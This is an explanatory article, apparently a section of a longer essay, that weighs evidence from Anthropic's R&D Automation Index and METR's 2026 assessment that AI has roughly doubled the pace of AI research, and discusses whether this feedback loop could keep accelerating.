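Anthropic publishes an R&D Automation Index, in which it estimates how much of its AI research and development its Claude models do. It reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of this work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. These figures are Anthropic's assessment of itself, and it used its own models to make the ratings.

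The index also does not measure speed. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did everything else at the old pace, all the work together would take 74% as long, a speed-up of only about 1.35 times. A larger speed-up would have to come from Claude's help with work that people still lead.

Anthropic also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Code is only one part of research, but Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's effective output. He had to assume that a line of code is as useful now as it was before 2025, though AI may well write longer or less valuable code. He noted that some of his colleagues disagreed.

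Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. In a May review, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report. The survey was small, its questions were coarse, and METR's own research had found that people are poor at judging how much AI speeds them up.

In September, Anthropic said it had found no sustained twofold acceleration it could attribute to AI. Cunningham and colleagues similarly concluded that month that the field's feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration on their own.

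### METR's investigation

The most detailed evidence came two months later, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers spent eleven weeks with data that Anthropic doesn't normally share, including test scores for unreleased models and figures on computing power. They also interviewed about fifteen employees.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main statistical evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

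A search for jumps would barely detect a doubling in the pace of progress. If Anthropic had released nothing all year and then published its best model in October 2026, two years of progress would have arrived in one, a jump of one year over the old trend. The company would have to keep up the doubled pace for ten years to get ten years ahead of that trend, and even then no single model might stand out.

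METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from a faster increase in the computing power used for training. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled, AI assistance alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace. That is slightly short of a doubling, so METR's central estimate is not far from Anthropic's September finding. Both numbers are too uncertain to show whether AI has more or less than doubled the pace.

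Staff gave much larger figures in informal Slack polls. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about twelve times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. A researcher who writes code in a twelfth of the time may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

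### How secure the doubling is

The estimate depends on the choice of data and method. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if models from other laboratories are included. According to Infobae, METR itself cautions that the index consists of tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. METR also notes that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the latest year look fast by comparison.

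Anthropic's technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it added newer models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi thinks these internal models rule out the view that Mythos was a single step up and the pace otherwise hasn't changed, though someone looking only at public models could still argue for it.

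Epoch's index of public models doesn't show a second acceleration. It rose in a straight line, by about 14 points a year, from September 2024 through September 2026. Anthropic could have sped up while the best public models as a group did not, for instance if it had been behind and was catching up. Or the public record may lag. If Anthropic's unreleased models are as far ahead as METR believes, Epoch's line should bend upwards once the company releases them or their successors, so outsiders will be able to test the claim.

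Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report with the company's own analysis.

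METR has some independence. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though companies give it free access to their models, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. It also contradicted its host, Anthropic, writing that the company's public risk report in August "overall understates" the acceleration under way. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

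The size of the effect surprised some researchers. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Ajeya Cotra of METR personally thought that Anthropic had also crossed the threshold its safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

### From a speed-up to r

A doubling in the pace of research shows that the feedback loop exists and is already large at one company, but it doesn't show that r is above 1. In the model above, the growth rate of software is r times the growth rate of cumulative effort. If AI suddenly doubles the research done each month, growth doubles at once whether r is 0.5 or 2. Later, progress slows again if r is 0.5 but keeps getting faster if r is 2.

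Researchers need to see how the speed-up changes as AI improves, and have about one year of data. METR saw no strong diminishing returns and no clear bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress in the next twelve months. This is some evidence for continued acceleration, but METR said it was not confident in its assessment and that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

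Anthropic's situation also differs from the one in the model. Its stock of computers isn't fixed, and METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute, so growth at the existing rate could still have contributed. People also still direct the research. Employees told METR that AI speeds it up mainly by assisting them, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Until AI can do all the work, people limit the total speed-up, as engineers did in chip design.

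Zvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's automation data, in which Claude leads the company's internal research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. The extrapolation uses about six months of self-reported ratings to predict a period more than twice as long, and the last part of the work may be the hardest to automate. If it is roughly right, though, researchers will soon be able to observe the returns on AI's own research effort instead of inferring them from human research.
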